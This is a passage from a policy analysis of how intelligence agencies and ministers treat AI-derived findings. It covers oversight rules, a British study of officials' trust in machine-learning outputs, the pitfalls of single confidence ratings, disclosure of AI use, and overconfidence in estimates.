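Individual departments can loosen their rules too. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive, which also covers its intelligence units. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department's chief AI officer can now waive any of the directive's requirements if the law and governmentwide policy allow it. The directive requires human oversight only for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects.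 AI that only flags an issue for a briefing might not meet that definition.

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a foreign ministry that also uses its scanning tool for trade policy might not qualify for the exemption. Even without the exemption, Article 14 would probably not apply to the tool, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, policing and border control, but not general horizon scanning.

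### How senior British officials reacted to AI findings

The main evidence on what decision-makers want to know comes from a study by Hughes and colleagues, who work with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned it with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials received findings from a fictional but technically plausible machine-learning system.

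The 16 officials scrutinised the AI-derived findings much more than officials usually scrutinise other intelligence. They were all uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could understand. A few asked for details of the model's training, past use and evaluation. They generally trusted AI more to detect events than to explain causes. They considered its findings a good reason to investigate, but not enough on their own to justify high-stakes action.

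The distinction between events and causes is sensible. If software finds a letter about export rules, a reviewer can read it, but if the software adds that Karsia is acting under pressure from a neighbour, there may be no document to check. The officials' caution about acting also fits the antimony example, where the flag alone justified asking the embassy a question but nothing more expensive.

However, the exercise can't show whether the extra scrutiny would have caught mistakes, because it did not measure how well officials told right findings from wrong ones. It also had no comparison group that received the same findings from a human source. Such a group would have been useful because people's stated preferences in the forecasting experiments did not predict how much advice influenced them. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful.

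Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, leaving others out of parts of it. One participant said they knew "so little about AI" that they didn't feel confident making a decision. A minister in that position might reject a good finding, or defer to whichever colleague sounds most expert.

The study is also nearly three years old, and Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as they became used to AI. Officials would be better calibrated if they asked fewer questions because a system had a good record, but easier to mislead if they did so just because they used a chatbot at home.

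### Reducing the technical measures to one rating

Ministers have little time, and many have little technical training. One participant in the British study thought a report had failed if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson had struggled with statistics and charts while he was prime minister during the pandemic. Hughes and colleagues therefore propose simplifying the technical information in stages as it moves towards the minister.

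Analysts would start with several measures, such as error rates, the origin of the training data, and the model's precision (positive predictive value) and recall (detection rate). They would reduce these to the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combine the two into a single "statistical confidence" rating. They would use this rating to help choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and write the statement about analytical confidence.

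Any single rating loses information. Suppose two systems each scan 1,000 items, of which 50 are real signals, and an office rates them by F1, which combines precision and recall:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 20 | 45 |
| False flags | 2 | 67 |
| Real signals missed | 30 | 5 |
| F1 | 56% | 56% |
| Chance that a flagged item is real | 91% | 40% |
| Chance that an unflagged item is real | 3% | 0.6% |

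The ratings are identical, but a minister should treat the two systems differently. A flag from System A is very probably right, while most of System B's flags are wrong. If neither system flags a country, the lack of a flag from System B is much more reassuring. Using overall accuracy instead would favour System A, at 97% to 93%, without showing that System A missed 30 signals.

A rating based on past performance can also mislead when the current case is unusual. The EU's conflict index, for example, works poorly in places with no recent conflict. If its overall rating were good because of its results in countries already at war, that rating would overstate its value in a peaceful one.

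Combining everything also makes it easy to confuse a low probability with weak evidence. Suppose a model's warnings of unrest have come true 40% of the time over several hundred warnings. The next warning then has about a 40% chance of being right, and the long record justifies confidence in that figure. If the model gets a poor rating for being wrong often, and the analyst therefore reports low confidence, the minister may think the 40% is a guess.

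Hughes and colleagues would keep the technical detail available on request, for example in annexes, and offer optional expert briefings just before important meetings. But officials who don't understand the single rating may not know what to ask for. For many flags, it would be enough to add one line on how often similar flags have been right and how many known events the system has missed.

The study recommended that PHIA write guidance on how to describe AI's limitations and when to mention AI. It also called for training for analysts and decision-makers, and an accreditation scheme for AI systems used in assessment. The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the study in a foreword but did not commit to its proposals. No public document appears to show whether the government has adopted them, though some of that work could be secret.

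### How much should ministers know about AI's role?

Participants in the British study generally thought that most finished assessments need only a brief statement that analysts used AI, because the analyst is still responsible for evaluating the system and allowing for its errors. When AI has a minor role, such as helping to corroborate a source, even mentioning it could overload the reader. Citing an interview with an official, the study also warns that details about a particular tool could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and discard other sources.

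In June 2026, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University argued in the CIA's journal for fuller disclosure. The researcher said agencies should require analysts to separate AI's contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used. Agencies should also keep audit logs and use reviews to find out when AI-derived judgements had led to mistakes.

The argument for this is that a language model can shape an analyst's thinking before the analyst writes anything. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot why Karsia might have sent its letter and receives four explanations. The analyst may never think of a fifth. The model would then have influenced the assessment's conclusion even if the analyst wrote every word.

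An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief similarly calls for American tradecraft standards to cover the data that goes into AI, a record of the prompts, and the reasons for choosing a model. It argues that the intelligence community's AI directive closes only part of this gap.

An agency could resolve some of the disagreement by logging the prompts in full for reviewers and showing the minister very little of that log. A minister has little use for 40 prompts, but a colleague reviewing the assessment might notice that the analyst asked "Why is Karsia planning a ban?" before establishing that Karsia was planning one. A full log would also have helped in the West Midlands case, where outsiders still can't tell whether someone asked Copilot a leading question.

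The agency would still have to decide when the minister needs to know about the AI. One reasonable test is whether the assessment's conclusion would change if the AI's output were wrong. In the Karsian case it probably wouldn't, because a colleague has read the key sentence in the original and the embassy has heard about the permits separately. An endnote about the software would be enough. But if a ministry's only evidence of an approaching coup is a model's forecast, the minister needs to know that, and how often such forecasts have been right.

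This test works less well when the software found nothing. An assessment that Karsia is calm may depend on a filter that discarded every report from its mining region, but the analyst has no particular output to question. When an assessment reports no warning signs, it should state which sources the software searched and how much of the discarded material people read.

Labelling every machine-derived finding would not solve the problem either. The CIA plans to build AI into all its analytic platforms, so nearly every assessment might soon carry a label, and ministers could not then use it to tell a well-checked finding from an unchecked one.

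The two sides also predict different mistakes. Officials in the British exercise were unusually suspicious of AI, while the study's warning about naming tools is based on the concern that ministers might trust a tool too much. Both could happen, depending on the minister and the tool. No published trial seems to have tested which kind of disclosure helps senior officials most. Researchers could give officials identical assessments with a full account of how AI was used, a short statement or no mention of AI, and plant errors in half the assessments. If a label made officials reject right and wrong findings equally often, it would have made them more suspicious without improving their judgement.

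### Officials who are too sure

Readers may feel too certain even when an assessment states its uncertainty correctly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were students at four advanced military education programmes, and more than 90% of most classes took part. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

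Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but especially prone to believing false statements. Almost all of them (96%) would have done better if they had been less certain of every judgement. Answering with words such as "likely" instead of percentages made no meaningful difference.

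In the antimony example, a public warning was worth issuing only if the probability was above 75%. A minister who felt 90% sure would issue one. But if the minister's confidence was no more accurate than that of the officials in the study, the real probability would be closer to 57%, and the warning would be a mistake.

The officials answered quick survey questions without advice from a machine, so the study measured their intuitions, not their considered assessments. Careful analysis can instead be underconfident, as David Mandel and Alan Barnes found in an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. An analyst may therefore give an overly cautious estimate to an overconfident minister.

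Two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. That would easily fit into a briefing for new ministers, though an improvement on survey questions might not carry over to a crisis. The study also recommends that analysts always consider several hypotheses, which should help to counter the tendency to believe false statements. A note on Karsia could include the rival explanation and the evidence that would settle the matter:

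> A Karsian ban on antimony exports from January is unlikely (about 30%). Our confidence is low. The letter's wording could also mean a licensing scheme. If customs officers start issuing January permits, a ban will become much less likely.

Experts can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes research by Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell on two urban planning organisations in the western United States, called Ocean and Mountain in the study. Both used UrbanSim, an AI-powered simulation that projects the effects of policies 20 years ahead. The research drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation.

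Ocean's planners stressed how detailed and sophisticated the model was. They showed the public 3D graphics and spoke of what "will happen". Their audiences came to treat the projections as reality and saw little need for the planners' expertise. Mountain's planners limited the detail, used ordinary charts and presented the model as secondary to expert judgement. Their audiences distinguished the projections from what might really happen.

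The research compared only two organisations, so other differences between them could explain part of the contrast. It also examined whether planners kept their authority, not whether their forecasts were right. Keeping authority can conflict with forecasting accurately, because experts who leave out detail make it harder for others to find their mistakes. A ministry that copies Mountain's simple charts should let other analysts see the figures behind them.

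UrbanSim gave highly speculative scenarios the same visual polish as more reliable predictions. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece describes a similar risk in American intelligence, which has detailed rules for endnotes but little guidance on making visual material objective. On a crisis map, an office could print each country's probability and use a different shade for countries where no analyst has reviewed the model's result. A minister would then be less likely to mistake an unchecked forecast for the ministry's considered judgement.
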